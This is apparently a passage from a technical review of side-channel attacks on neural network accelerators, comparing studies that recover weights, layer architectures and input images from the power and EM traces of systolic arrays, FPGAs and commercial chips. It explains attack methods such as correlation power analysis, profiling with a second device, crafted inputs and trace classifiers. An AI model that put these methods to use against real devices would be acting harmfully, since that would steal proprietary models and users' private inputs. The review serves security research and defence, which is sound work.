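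The first test of whether the PEs are independent compared the correct prediction for one PE with the power of another. In the first cycle, the highest correlation between the two was 1, which means that some other weights gave a PE exactly the same pattern of power. An attacker who looks only at the first multiplication cannot tell such weights apart. In later cycles the running sums differ more, and the maximum correlation fell until about the ninth multiplication, then stayed roughly the same.

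Later cycles are therefore better targets, but they require more guesses. The change in a register at the second multiplication depends on two weights, which have 65,536 possible combinations. By the eighth multiplication there are $2^{64}$ combinations, which Brosch and colleagues treat as the most an attacker could manage.

As the number of PEs grew, the correlation of the correct guess fell until a wrong guess had a higher one. This happened at about 10 PEs for the first multiplication and about 15 for later ones. The simulation contains no measurement noise, so better equipment would not raise either limit.

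Brosch and colleagues also express the limit as an SNR, so that it isn't tied to a particular number of PEs. On average, the correct guess ranked first only if the SNR was at least 0.045. In the worst case, with an early multiplication or many PEs, the required SNR was about 0.1, and elsewhere in the paper they put the boundary at about 0.02. The threshold is better read as an order of magnitude than as an exact value.

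In the model of independent PEs, an SNR of 0.045 corresponds to about 23 PEs, but the simulation has only 15. A gap in this direction would be expected if the PEs' power consumption is positively correlated. Two independent PEs have a combined variance of $2\sigma^2$, while two PEs with a correlation of 0.29, like the pair in the systolic array, have a combined variance of about $2.6\sigma^2$. The other PEs then hide the target behind more noise than the same number of independent PEs would produce.

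In parallel encryption with random data, an attacker can overcome an SNR of 0.02 by collecting more traces, but in an array with shared inputs, a wrong weight can still rank first when the SNR is below the threshold, no matter how many traces the attacker collects.

### A correlation that stops falling

One would expect the correlation of the correct guess to sink towards zero as more PEs join in. In the simulation it fell quickly at first and then levelled off, and beyond 30 PEs it hardly moved. Brosch and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to it:

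$$\rho(n) = a\,e^{-b\,n} + c$$

Here $n$ is the number of PEs, $b$ determines how fast the correlation falls, $c$ is the floor at which it settles, and $a$ is how far above the floor the curve would start at $n = 0$. The values depend on the design and on the multiplication under attack. For the first and the eighth multiplication, the fits are

$$\rho_{\text{first}}(n) = 0.369\,e^{-0.637\,n} + 0.534$$

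$$\rho_{\text{eighth}}(n) = 0.482\,e^{-0.507\,n} + 0.393$$

In the second formula, each additional PE reduces the gap between the correlation and its floor by about 40 percent. With eight PEs, the correlation is within 0.01 of the floor.

| PEs | Independent inputs, $1/\sqrt n$ | Shared input, first multiplication | Shared input, eighth multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
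| 8 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| 32 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.39 |

(The curves describe larger arrays better than very small ones. For one PE, the second formula gives 0.68, although the simulated correlation is 1.)

The attacks worked better with independent inputs than with shared inputs, and better on the eighth multiplication than on the first, which is the opposite of what this table suggests. With independent inputs, a correlation of 0.18 is enough given enough traces, while with shared inputs 0.39 is useless. The first multiplication has the highest floor of all, yet it became unreadable with the fewest PEs, about 10.

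An attacker can identify a weight even from a low correlation, as long as the correct guess correlates with the measured power more strongly than the 255 wrong guesses, or the tens of thousands of wrong guesses if the attack targets several weights at once. Li and colleagues identified the weights of a single column of three PEs with a correlation of only about 0.06, because every wrong guess had a lower one. In a large array with shared inputs, the power of every PE depends on the same input, and so does the predicted power for nearly every possible weight. The correct guess therefore matches the total power fairly well, but many wrong guesses match it about as well, and one of them is likely to fit the particular mixture of weights slightly better.

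A simplified model explains the floor. Suppose the power of any two PEs has the same correlation $r$. The correlation between one PE and the total is then

$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)\,r}{n}}$$

The expression equals $1/\sqrt n$ when $r$ is zero and approaches $\sqrt r$ as $n$ grows when $r$ is positive. The floor of 0.393 would correspond to an $r$ of about 0.15. This figure is only a rough average, because the correlation varies between real pairs of PEs and is negative for some.

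Brosch and colleagues instead attribute the correlation floor to the width of the register, which limits how many values the power can take. This cannot be the whole explanation, because registers of the same width would impose the same limit on PEs with independent inputs, and the correlation for those PEs does keep falling.

### The same array on an FPGA

Brosch and colleagues then built the array on a commercial test board with an Artix-7, a common mid-range FPGA, and varied the number of PEs. They ran it at 1 MHz and measured the current through a small resistor in the supply line, taking 625 readings per clock cycle. They recorded 100,000 traces for each configuration, using random inputs and fixed weights.

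The first multiplication produced no detectable leakage, even with a single PE. The chip loads the next input while the register stores the first product, and this loading affected the traces more than the register did. The simulation does not include the loading.

For a single PE, the attack worked at the second multiplication, where about 20,000 traces were enough to recover both of the weights involved. On the real chip, the correct guess had a correlation of about 0.79 and the best wrong guess about 0.77. This gap was much smaller than in the simulation, where the correlations were 1 and about 0.2.

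When several PEs run at once, each has its own correct answer, and finding any of them would count as a success. With about eight or more PEs, no correct guess ranked first. Targeting the eighth multiplication did not help, although the simulation had predicted it would be a better target and the attacker was assumed to know the seven earlier weights, leaving only 256 candidates for the eighth.

Trained networks do not have evenly distributed weights, so Brosch and colleagues repeated the measurement with weights from a network that recognizes handwritten digits, and the simulation with normally distributed weights. Both gave nearly the same results as before.

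The difference between about 15 PEs in the simulation and about eight on the chip has been attributed to the circuit's other activity and to the measuring equipment. This noise is largely unrelated to the weights, so averaging more traces should reduce it and might let an attacker get somewhat beyond eight PEs. The simulated limit of about 15 would still apply because it does not depend on this noise.

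### How far the result reaches

Brosch and colleagues conclude that parallel execution itself improves security, and that an array with more than 15 PEs processing the same input needs no masking if the only threat is an attacker measuring whole-chip power. Whether designers can rely on this depends on several conditions.

The most important factor is whether the processing elements (PEs) share an input. If they work on unrelated inputs, their noise is independent, and Brosch and colleagues say that more measurements can then compensate for it. The number of PEs is therefore a poor measure of protection unless one also knows how the inputs reach them.

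Many designs fall in between. One accelerator that Brosch and colleagues discuss has an 8 × 8 grid, in which each line multiplies one input by eight weights while the other 56 PEs process different data. The simulation suggests that an attack can succeed when eight PEs share an input, but the measurements suggest that eight is already too many, and the other 56 add further noise. Brosch and colleagues did not test this or any other mixed design and leave them to future research.

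The measurements also come from one small design on one type of chip. The simulation counts only the registers, which dominate the leakage in this design after the first multiplication. A chip whose multipliers or data lines leak more strongly could hide a single processing element better or worse.

Brosch and colleagues ran the array at 1 MHz because, at higher frequencies, the capacitors on the supply line smear the power of one clock cycle into the next. Commercial accelerators typically run at hundreds of megahertz, so the same array would be harder to attack in a product than in the laboratory.

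The attacker was also weaker than a real one might be, with no local probe and no identical device for profiling. Profiling allowed Li and colleagues to recover all the weights of their 3 × 3 array.

Finally, the attacker predicted the power of one PE at a time and treated everything else as noise, although the total power depends on all the weights together. In the example with the weights 5 and 11, a prediction for the correct pair would match the total power perfectly, whereas the best single weight reached only 0.95. But two eight-bit weights have 65,536 possible combinations, eight have $2^{64}$ and 15 have $2^{120}$, so Brosch and colleagues rule out predicting all the PEs at once.

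This barrier comes from the amount of computation required, not from missing information, and it can be lower on other hardware. *Kraken* (2026) describes a GPU attack that needed fewer traces because its leakage model covered all 32 threads running in step.

The unknown order of the secrets also protects a network less than it protects a key. A key is useless with its bytes in the wrong order, but swapping two neurons in a hidden layer doesn't change what the network computes, as long as the weights that connect them to the next layer are swapped too.

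## Recovering weights from small arrays in the laboratory

Even if an attacker cannot time or measure any individual PE, parallelism protects the weights only if the attacker also cannot work them out from the array's combined activity. Three research groups have tested this on circuits small enough to build on a laboratory board, and all three recovered weights. How many they recovered, and how much effort it took, depended mostly on which PEs worked on the same inputs and whether the attacker owned a second, identical device.

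### Tables and crafted inputs

*Leaky Nets* (2021) describes a timing attack that recovers neural network weights from microcontrollers. For floating-point weights, the attack uses a table, prepared in advance, of how long the processor takes to multiply each of 128 input values by each of 128 weight values. On one 8-bit microcontroller, no two weights produced the same pattern of times. The attack also uses crafted inputs that are zero in all but one or two places, so that a neuron's sum depends on a single unknown weight and the bias. The time ReLU takes then reveals the sign of the sum. The attack recovered the weights of a two-layer network for handwritten digits, exactly for fixed-point and binary weights and to within 1 percent for floating-point ones.

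All of this requires timing individual operations. According to the paper, this is very difficult on an FPGA or ASIC, where many processing elements work at once, but larger tables and crafted inputs may still make an attack possible.

Larger timing tables would not help against an ordinary array, because every entry would be a single clock cycle. The idea could carry over only through power measurements. Two groups had already published power attacks on FPGA accelerators when *Leaky Nets* appeared, and neither used a table or crafted inputs.

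### Parallel additions on unrelated inputs

Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu (2020), in *MaskedNet*, attacked a binary network, in which every weight is either −1 or +1. The network recognizes handwritten digits and has three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons each. It runs on an FPGA at 24 MHz and computes one neuron at a time, but performs up to 1,024 of that neuron's additions in parallel. An adder tree adds the 784 weighted pixels in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, and so on until a single number remains after ten stages. Registers store the results of every stage.

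The attacker in this study knows everything about the network and the circuit except the weights, and measures the power consumption of the whole chip while it processes random images. The attack requires neither a second device nor the network's outputs. Each register in the second stage holds a sum over four pixels, so only 16 combinations of weights are possible. The correct combination stood out with 99.99 percent confidence after 40,000 to 45,000 traces. The only other candidate was the same combination with all four signs reversed, which the team had expected and did not consider an obstacle.

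For the weights of the unprotected design, 40,000 traces is the safer figure. The paper's abstract gives 200, which comes from the protected design with its random number generator switched off. Dubey and colleagues treat this as equivalent to an unprotected design, but those tests also covered the activation function and the output layer.

The many simultaneous additions gave little protection because they work on different inputs. Within any one stage of the tree, no two registers depend on the same pixel. For 784 pixels the tree has 787 registers, 392 of them in the first stage and 196 in the second. If all of them used independent and equally variable power, the correct guess would have a correlation of $1/\sqrt{787}$, or about 0.036, and would reach 99.99 percent confidence after roughly 12,000 traces. The measured figure is three to four times higher, and noise from the rest of the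 chip could account for the difference. (Registers on the same branch of the tree do share pixels, so their power is not fully independent.)

### Eight-bit weights that resemble one another

Binary weights are an easy case because each has only two possible values. An eight-bit weight has 256, and many of them produce similar power traces.

Yoshida, Shiozaki and colleagues (2021), in *Model Reverse-Engineering Attack against Systolic-Array-Based DNN Accelerator Using Correlation Power Analysis*, built two 3 × 3 arrays on an FPGA and loaded each with nine eight-bit weights. One, like the grid Li and colleagues built, has the layout of Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), in which the weights stay in place. The other is a wavefront array, in which each PE keeps its own running sum while inputs and weights move past it.

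Yoshida and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the hardware design and the structure of the network and can feed in any data, although the experiments used random numbers. The attacker has no second device for profiling and does not see the network's outputs. They also assume that the device stores its weights encrypted, but this does not stop the attack because the chip has to decrypt the weights before it can calculate with them.

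The main difficulty was again the aliasing between a weight and its doubles in the first multiplication. On one PE, the correct first weight ranked first after about 200 traces, but its lead over the other candidates stayed small as the team added more. The second weight, whose product the PE adds to an earlier sum, was clear after fewer than 100 traces.

An error in the first weight carries over to the later ones, because the predictions for each weight depend on the weights before it. For one PE of the wavefront array, the analysis returned 11, 23 and 36 when the true weights were 22, 46 and 73. Yoshida's team and Li and colleagues both handled this by keeping several candidates for the first weight until they could tell from the later weights which fitted best.

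With that refinement and 20,000 traces, Yoshida and colleagues recovered all nine weights of the wavefront array, whereas ordinary correlation power analysis had recovered only seven correctly. On the TPU-like array, the refined analysis recovered only six weights even with 50,000 traces, and narrowed the other three to two candidates each.

Each group of weights processes three sets of inputs, so an attacker gets three readings of each weight. For those three weights, two readings gave −23, −5 and −26, and only one gave the correct −92, −20 and −104. An attacker who went with the majority would have chosen weights a quarter of the correct size. Yoshida and colleagues suggest loading the candidates into a test device and comparing its outputs with the target's, but they knew of no study that had confirmed individual weights this way.

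Li and colleagues met the same problem in their column of three PEs. The first weight, 120, did not emerge from 100,000 traces when they analyzed it alone, and the correct value ranked only about fiftieth. Judged together with the two weights below it, it emerged from 20,000. (They increased the number of traces in steps of 10,000, so their figures are approximate.)

### Neighbours that add up the same inputs

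Li and colleagues recovered the weights of only one column when they applied the same analysis to their 3 × 3 grid. The rightmost column again took 20,000 traces. They had not recovered the other two after 460,000 traces, when they ran out of measuring time. The middle column held 120, 73 and −96, the same weights they had recovered from a standalone column with 20,000 traces.

The protection came from the other columns rather than from measurement noise. Li and colleagues simulated 460,000 traces of the grid without noise and could again read only the rightmost column. On the real board, they then loaded zeros into two of the three columns, so that only one column did arithmetic, and recovered the weights of each column tested this way within 30,000 traces.

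The array schedules PEs on the same diagonal to work on the same vector in the same cycle. In a 3 × 3 grid, the longest diagonal runs from the top right PE through the centre to the bottom left. The sum in the top right PE depends only on the first number of the vector, and the sum in the centre depends on the first two.

Li and colleagues calculated a correlation of 0.29 for these two PEs and −0.13 for a pair on the next diagonal, the right PE of the middle row and the middle PE of the bottom row. No two PEs in the same column work on the same vector at once, and the correlation between them was zero.

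These figures do not fully explain the results. The attack failed on the leftmost column, even though its PEs had correlations of at most 0.01 with any of the other PEs compared, and succeeded on the rightmost column, even though both of the large correlations involve it.

One reason may be that the figures compare PEs holding their true weights, whereas wrong guesses mislead an attacker. A wrong guess for one PE can predict activity that resembles its neighbour's, even if the correct guess does not. The neighbour above and to the right is especially easy to match, because its sum contains only numbers that also enter the target's sum. The sum in the neighbour below and to the left includes one more random number, which weakens the resemblance. PEs in the rightmost column have no neighbour on the right.

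Li and colleagues offer a related explanation, that the inputs stop moving when they reach the last column, and they believe the column farthest from the inputs is generally the most exposed. They tested this on one grid with one set of weights. The correlation between two PEs depends on the weights they hold, so other weights might have been easier or harder to recover. Different weights may also partly explain why Yoshida and colleagues recovered more from a similar array.

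### A second device

Li and colleagues then gave the attacker an identical board whose weights the attacker can set. With the weights set to zero, the attacker can record everything the chip does apart from the MACs and subtract this background from the target's traces. The attack still failed on two columns after 460,000 traces, because the MACs of neighbouring columns remained in the signal.

The attack succeeded once the second board also reproduced the MACs of the columns whose weights the attacker already knew. After the attacker subtracted the power used by those MACs, the grid behaved like a single column, and 40,000 traces were enough to recover all nine weights. The team recorded 60,000 traces from the target and 120,000 from the second board.

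The choice of leakage model also mattered. Even with the second board's background recording, the attack recovered no weights from 460,000 traces when its model counted the ones in a register instead of the bits that flipped. A model that followed only one bit of the register also failed.

Nešković, Mulhem and colleagues (2023), in *SystemC Model of Power Side-Channel Attacks Against AI Accelerators*, report a far more efficient attack on a simulated 3 × 3 array. Their attacker profiles each PE in advance and chooses the inputs, setting many of them to zero so that most of the array has nothing to compute. The attack recovered all nine weights from about 15 traces. They say that an attacker who tunes the inputs could in theory attack a systolic array of any size.

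Nešković and colleagues' simulation made the attack easier than it would be on a real board. Their profiling attack worked down to an SNR of 2 and recovered nothing below that, at least with the amount of profiling they did. In Li and colleagues' work, the correct guess for the rightmost column had a correlation of 0.39 in the noise-free simulation and 0.06 on the board. If that simulation modelled the array's own power correctly, the noise on the board had about 35 times the variance of that power, which is an SNR of about 0.03. Nešković and colleagues also checked their power model against a detailed simulation of the circuit's gates. The two agreed fairly well for a single PE, with a correlation of up to 0.65, but the rank correlation for the whole array was only 0.27. The figure of 15 traces is therefore better read as a lower bound for ideal conditions than as a forecast.

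### Nine PEs that give way and eight that do not

Brosch and colleagues could not extract any weight from eight or more PEs on an FPGA, but these studies recovered weights from arrays of nine PEs. The table compares the experiments on real hardware.

| Experiment | Operations in parallel | Working on the same inputs at once | Second device | Weights recovered | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubey and colleagues, binary network | up to 1,024 additions | none within a stage | no | yes | 40,000–45,000 |
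| Yoshida and colleagues, wavefront array | 9 PEs | none at the same stage of a sum | no | 9 of 9 | 20,000 |
| Yoshida and colleagues, TPU-like array | 9 PEs | up to 3 | no | 6 of 9 | 50,000 |
| Li and colleagues, column | 3 PEs | none | no | 3 of 3 | 20,000 |
| Li and colleagues, grid | 9 PEs | up to 3 | no | 3 of 9 | 460,000 |
| Li and colleagues, grid | 9 PEs | up to 3 | yes | 9 of 9 | 40,000 |
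| Brosch and colleagues, broadcast | 8 or more PEs | all | no | none | 100,000 |

The number of operations in the second column is a poor predictor of the outcome. Without a second device, the attacks worked best where parallel operations used different inputs, worked partly where up to three PEs shared an input, and failed where all PEs shared one. A grid of nine PEs is still below the limit that Brosch and colleagues found, because that limit applies to the number of PEs that receive the same value in the same cycle.

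In a larger systolic array, more PEs can work on the same vector. These PEs lie along a diagonal, which contains at most as many PEs as the array's shorter side, so up to eight share a vector in an 8 × 8 grid and up to 256 in a 256 × 256 grid. Yoshida and colleagues write that an attacker could in principle treat a larger array in the same way. Brosch and colleagues' result is evidence against this for an attacker without a second device, although PEs on a diagonal share their inputs less completely than PEs in a broadcast design. Neither group tested a larger systolic array.

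The attackers also used different methods. The attack on the grid succeeded with profiling, but none of these experiments tried profiling on an array in which eight or more PEs share an input. Li and colleagues' attack also needed a starting point, and it used the rightmost column, which could be read without the second device. In a broadcast array, neighbouring PEs receive each input at the same moment, so no PE is as exposed as those in that column.

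Differences in hardware and measuring equipment also make it hard to compare the numbers of traces. Brosch and colleagues needed about 20,000 traces for a single PE, as many as Li and colleagues needed for a column of three. Brosch and colleagues needed them to distinguish a strong correlation from another of similar strength, whereas Li and colleagues needed them to detect a weak correlation in the noise.

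### What carried over from microcontrollers

The conjecture in *Leaky Nets* was partly right. Measuring a device in advance, or profiling it, also worked on arrays, but with power measurements instead of operation times. Profiling made it possible to recover weights from the 3 × 3 grid, which had largely resisted attacks without it, and researchers continue to develop the technique. *Guess My Weight* (2026) presents a profiled attack that recovers a single floating-point weight from the power a device uses when multiplying that weight by a known input.

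The power records are harder to reuse than the timing tables they replace. An attacker builds a timing table once for a processor and can use it on any network that runs there. Li and colleagues' reference traces depend on the exact attack inputs and on the weights recovered so far, so the attacker has to record new traces for every network. Nešković and colleagues needed a separate profile for each PE because a profile of one PE did not fit the others.

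Crafted inputs have worked on real hardware only in restricted cases. The attacks on real boards by Dubey, Yoshida, Li and their colleagues all used random inputs. The 15-trace attack with crafted inputs has been shown only in simulation. On real accelerators, Hua, Zhang and Suh's attack through memory traffic applies only to designs that remove zeros from that traffic. Brosch and colleagues discuss an attack on a highly parallel accelerator that recovered weights only for kernels with one input channel and one output channel. Horváth and colleagues note that this attack required carefully chosen inputs.

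Crafted inputs are effective on a microcontroller because it handles one product at a time. If all inputs but one are zero, a single weight determines the neuron's sum, and the processor computes that sum separately from all others. In a broadcast array, the one remaining input still reaches every PE at once. Zero inputs suppress activity in the PEs that receive them, but cannot separate the activity of PEs that share the same input.

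### From nine weights to a whole network

Horváth and colleagues point out that most attacks on weights are demonstrated on only nine, a single 3 × 3 kernel, while current networks can have millions. The work grows in proportion to the number of weights, and a network with a million would fill a 3 × 3 array more than 111,000 times. One run of the network passes through all of these fillings, so an attacker would not need new traces for each, but every trace would have to be longer and the analysis would have to be repeated for each group of weights. Li and colleagues regard this linear growth as unavoidable, and in their attack the number of reference recordings also increases with the number of columns.

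Errors in the recovered weights are a further obstacle. The attacker knows the inputs of the first layer but has to calculate those of the second from the weights already recovered, so a mistake in one layer distorts the predictions for the next. Horváth and colleagues tested the effect of such errors by adding random ones to the weights of several image classifiers. MobileNet, a network designed for small devices, stayed above 77.8 percent accuracy only if the correlation between the altered and original weights exceeded 0.9994. They estimated that attacks could reach at most about 0.9975. DenseNet-121 has over four times as many layers but tolerated larger errors, staying above 80 percent accuracy down to a correlation of about 0.997.

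These simulations spread small errors evenly over all weights, which suits floating-point weights that an attacker can only approximate. Yoshida and colleagues instead recovered most of their arrays' weights exactly but got a few groups wrong by a factor of two or four. Horváth and colleagues did not simulate that pattern, so their thresholds may not apply to it.

All three groups assumed that the attacker knows the hardware design. Horváth and colleagues' comparison of published attacks lists this condition only for Yoshida and colleagues, but Dubey's and Li's teams also rely on it. They consider it realistic because hardware designs are often public while trained weights are not. If a manufacturer keeps the design secret, the attacker would first have to find out how data moves through the array. The leakage models that failed on Li and colleagues' grid show that the attack depends heavily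 on predicting the right bit flips.

The slow clocks limit these results less than they seem to. Li and colleagues' arrays ran at only 1.5 MHz, but Dubey and colleagues attacked a design running at 24 MHz with only about ten readings per clock cycle, and they expected that even fewer would be enough if the attacker recorded more traces. However, 24 MHz is still far below the speed of commercial accelerators, and their board was built for power measurements and produced little noise. They warn that noise would be much higher in a real-life setting and that every attack would need more traces.

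## What parallelism does not hide: architecture and inputs

In the attacks on small arrays, PEs that processed the same input made one another's weights harder to find, and in a large enough broadcast array they hid the weights completely. Parallelism does not hide a network's architecture or inputs in the same way. A layer's type and size determine what all the PEs do for thousands of clock cycles, and an input image affects the calculations in every layer. These effects add up across the array, and researchers have recovered both architectures and images, even from commercially available chips.

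### Why some secrets add up

Suppose an array has 256 PEs whose power varies independently from cycle to cycle, each with a standard deviation of 2 units. The total power then has a standard deviation of 2 × √256 = 32 units. If a different weight in one PE changes that PE's average power by 1 unit, the total changes by 1 unit, about 3 percent of its standard deviation. If a different kind of layer changes every PE's average power by 1 unit, the total changes by 256 units, eight times its standard deviation.

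For $n$ PEs with standard deviation $\sigma$ and a change of $\delta$ per PE, the size of the change relative to the variation is

$$\frac{\delta}{\sigma\sqrt n}\ \text{ if one PE changes,} \qquad \frac{n\,\delta}{\sigma\sqrt n} = \frac{\delta\sqrt n}{\sigma}\ \text{ if all of them do.}$$

Quadrupling the number of processing elements makes a change in one of them half as visible and a change in all of them twice as visible.

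PEs that share an input vary together, so less of their variation cancels out. If each pair of PEs had a correlation of 0.15, roughly the average that would explain the floor in Brosch and colleagues' simulation, the total would have a standard deviation of about 200 units. A shift of 256 units would then be only 1.3 standard deviations. But a layer's type stays the same over its many cycles, and averaging 100 cycles with unrelated inputs reduces the standard deviation to 20 units, so the shift stands out again. This averaging does not reveal a weight, because it leaves only the combined effect of all the weights in the array.

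An attacker also has fewer possible architectures to tell apart than possible sets of weights. Designers usually choose a layer's settings from a short list, whereas a layer can have millions of weights with 256 possible values each.

### Batches of eight kernels

NVDLA, NVIDIA's open-source accelerator design, divides up its work in a way that makes a layer's size visible. Its smallest version computes up to eight kernels at once. In *AI Attacks AI*, Gupta, Jati and Chattopadhyay loaded this version onto an FPGA and measured its power while Linux ran on a processor on the same chip.

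Power rose with the number of kernels running at once. When a layer had 20 kernels, the trace had three stretches of equal length, for batches of 8, 8 and 4. A layer of 500 neurons produced 62 long peaks and one small one, because 500 is 62 × 8 + 4. Larger kernels took longer, and larger strides took less time.

Some differences were too small to see in the traces. For example, a pooling layer reduces neighbouring values to either their maximum or their average, and the traces of the two variants looked the same. Gupta and colleagues therefore trained eight classifiers, each for one setting or pair of settings, on traces from their own small networks. They tested the classifiers on 100 traces from LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits. The classifier for the pooling type was right 95 percent of the time, and the others were right 97 to 100 percent of the time.

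Each classifier distinguished between only a few options, such as three kernel sizes, and the LeNet traces came from the network's first convolutional and pooling layers. Gupta and colleagues expect the method to work on larger networks, because these consist of the same kinds of layers, but they did not test this. They did not try to recover weights or inputs, which they say would require a different kind of attack.

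### Every layer of a commercial chip

Google's Edge TPU is a harder target. It is an ASIC for running neural networks on small devices, and Google has not disclosed its internal design. In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) concluded from the chip's EM emissions that it runs at 500 MHz. This would fit a 64 × 64 grid of multipliers, which would perform about 2 trillion MACs per second. Counting multiplications and additions separately gives 4 trillion operations per second, the speed Google advertises. The chip would then have 4,096 PEs, although it is unclear how many share an input.

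Kurian and colleagues ran candidate layers on the chip, compared their EM traces with that of the unknown network, and kept the best match before moving on to the next layer. They had to identify the layers in order because a layer's trace also depends on the data it receives. The same pooling layer produced very different traces after a convolutional layer with 8 kernels and after one with 32, which gave it four times as much data to process.

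By their count, a single layer has 5,528 possible configurations, so two layers together have about 30 million. Identifying the layers one at a time leaves only 5,528 candidates for each. One trace per candidate was enough, but each layer still took about three hours. At that rate, a 28-layer network would take three and a half days, and the largest one they tested, with 242 layers, would take a month.

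Kurian and colleagues report an average accuracy of 99.91 percent across 18 image-processing networks. They measured the error for each network as the number of corrections needed to turn the recovered description into the true one, divided by the length of the true description. They recovered 14 of the networks without error. In MobileNet V2, they got one of 308 settings wrong, inferring 963 neurons for a layer that has 965.

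The figure leaves out how the layers connect. In 17 of the 18 networks, some layers combine the outputs of two earlier layers, either by adding them or by placing them side by side. The trace showed that such a layer existed, and one of its inputs clearly came from the layer just before it, but the other could have come from any earlier layer. Kurian and colleagues assumed that the attacker would guess it correctly. They could find the missing connection for additions by setting weights in the unknown network to zero, which an attacker may not be able to do. This did not work for layers that place outputs side by side. A wrong guess did not affect the identification of later layers.

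The attack did not target weights, so an attacker would learn the network's architecture in detail but would still have to train it. The attacker must also be able to run their own models on the device, which anyone can do on the development board that Kurian and colleagues used, but not necessarily on a finished product.

### Settings of the hardware

Many FPGA accelerators come from FINN, an open-source tool that turns a trained network into a circuit. Unlike the Edge TPU, a FINN circuit has separate PEs for every layer, and all layers work at the same time on different images. A power measurement of the chip therefore combines the consumption of different layers as well as different PEs. The designer chooses how many PEs each layer gets and how many bits each number has.

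In *Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters* (2025), Lomet, Salvador and colleagues built eight versions of one small network, combining four degrees of parallelism with bit widths of four or six. They measured power with a sensor built from the FPGA's own logic. From a single trace, a classifier identified the degree of parallelism in 99.7 percent of cases and the bit width in about 94 percent.

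Averaging four traces raised both figures to 99.96 percent, even though each trace came from a different, unknown image. All four traces used the same settings, so averaging removed only the differences between the images. With a simpler classifier, the less parallel versions were harder to tell apart than the more parallel ones.

This attacker knew the network, the tool and the eight possible versions, and only had to find out which version was running. Lomet and colleagues present the result as a first step towards attacks that assume knowledge of the hardware.

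Hardware settings can also conceal the size of a layer. If a layer has 64 neurons but only 16 PEs, the PEs process it in four rounds. Meyers (2026), in *Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators*, trained a classifier to distinguish layers of 16, 20 and 32 neurons when each neuron had its own PE. The classifier made no mistakes on such layers, but when neurons shared PEs it was right only 44 percent of the time, little better than guessing. A second classifier identified the number of rounds with at least 98 percent accuracy at room temperature. Once the number of rounds was known, the layer size could be identified without error in the four-round case, which Meyers reports in detail.

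### Naming the network from a slow sensor

An attacker who only wants to know which of several familiar networks a device is running needs very little detail. Many boards that combine an FPGA with ordinary processor cores have built-in sensors that monitor their power supply. In *AmpereBleed*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues found that any program on the processor can read these sensors without special permissions. They used the readings to identify networks running on AMD's DPU, a commercial accelerator with encrypted design files.

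By default, the sensor's reading changes only every 35 milliseconds. The FPGA in the experiment ran at 300 MHz and went through more than 10 million clock cycles in that time, so the readings could not show an individual MAC. Yet one second of current readings, fewer than 30 values, was enough to identify the right network out of 39 in 98 percent of cases. Three seconds raised the accuracy to 99.7 percent, while guessing would give 2.6 percent. Voltage readings reached only about 12 percent, because the board keeps the voltage almost constant while the current changes with the workload.

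Zhang and colleagues had recorded all 39 networks beforehand, and their classifier can only output one of them, even if the device is running a different network. It also does not directly reveal the weights. But if a company uses a public network without retraining it, an attacker who identifies the network can look up its weights.

### The input that all PEs share

Unlike weights, secret inputs change with every run, so the attacker may have only one trace of each. Parallelism can still expose them. In the earlier example, the combined power of two PEs with the weights 5 and 11 pointed to a wrong weight. An attacker who already knows both weights can use the same measurements to find the input. A total of 8 occurs only if the input is 5, a total of 7 only if it is 7, and a total of 6 only if it is 3 or 6. The input is easier to find than the weights because both PEs share it and respond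 to it.

Real accelerators process far more data at once, and the attacker usually does not know the weights. Researchers therefore record traces for many known inputs and train a neural network to interpret new traces. The network may be trained to classify the image the accelerator is processing or to reconstruct it. Classification is much easier because it chooses among a few categories instead of recovering hundreds or thousands of pixel values, but the class alone can be enough to breach someone's privacy.

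### Recognizing the class of an image

Liu, Miteloudi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Semantic Leakage in Edge FPGA Implementations of Neural Networks*, tested whether EM traces reveal the class of an image. They used FINN to implement a network on an FPGA and ran it on 10,000 small colour images from ten classes. A classifier trained on 90 percent of the traces identified the correct class for 43.8 percent of the rest, compared with 10 percent for guessing. The network on the FPGA, which processes the images directly, is 89 percent accurate.

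They then changed the number of PEs and the number of inputs that each PE processes at once:

| Design | Images per second | Class recognized from the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Least parallel | 241 | 26.6% |
| Medium | 1,531 | 39.2% |
| Most parallel | 3,144 | 50.2% |

The most parallel design leaked the most, which is the opposite of what the parallelism argument would predict. (Liu and colleagues write that more "folding" reduces leakage. By this they mean fewer PEs taking more turns, whereas Lomet and colleagues use the word for more parallelism.)

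The number of PEs may not be the only cause. The least parallel design emitted its signal at a different point on the board, so Liu and colleagues had to move the probe, and that design's traces were weaker and noisier. Three versions of one network are also too few to establish a general rule.

Liu and colleagues built four versions of the network that differed only in the FPGA blocks used for storage and arithmetic. A classifier trained on one version worked on that version but did little better than guessing on the others, with about 15 percent accuracy at best. An attacker who knew the network would therefore still need a very similar circuit for training.

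### Reconstructing the image

Meyers's thesis describes an attack that reconstructs the input image. The accelerator was a LeNet built with FINN on a small FPGA, and sensors on the same chip recorded its voltage. A generative neural network learned to turn these recordings into images, using 60,000 images of handwritten digits. The test used 10,000 new images on a second board, with a newly compiled version of the circuit.

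The researchers tested the reconstructed digits on the original network, which recognized 96.4 percent of them, compared with 98.7 percent of the real images. Heating the second board to 70 °C lowered recognition of the reconstructed digits only to 94.6 percent.

This measure cannot fully separate reconstructing an input from recognizing its class, because a generator that learned only which digit was present and always drew a typical example of it would also score well. The thesis therefore also reports structural similarity, which compares brightness, contrast and structure on a scale from −1 to 1. It averaged 0.62 for the digits, and Meyers notes that a compressed JPEG photograph can score about 0.69. Scoring typical digits of the right class in the same way would have shown how much of this similarity came from the trace.

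Reconstructions of small clothing pictures were worse. The network recognized at most 65 percent of them, compared with 88 percent of the originals, and the similarity fell to 0.38. On a larger FPGA, the network recognized only 55 percent of the reconstructed digits, or 73 percent when the generator had been trained on that board. Meyers attributes the drop to weaker voltage fluctuations on the larger chip. All these images were grayscale and only 28 pixels wide, and the generator had been trained on pictures of the same kind. The thesis also describes an attack that reconstructs recordings of spoken words.

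In a further test, the researchers retrained the accelerator's network from a different random start, which gave it new weights, but kept the old generator. The original type of network still recognized about 93 percent of the reconstructed digits. The attacker needed to know the architecture but not the victim's weights, so an array that hides its weights perfectly may still reveal its inputs.

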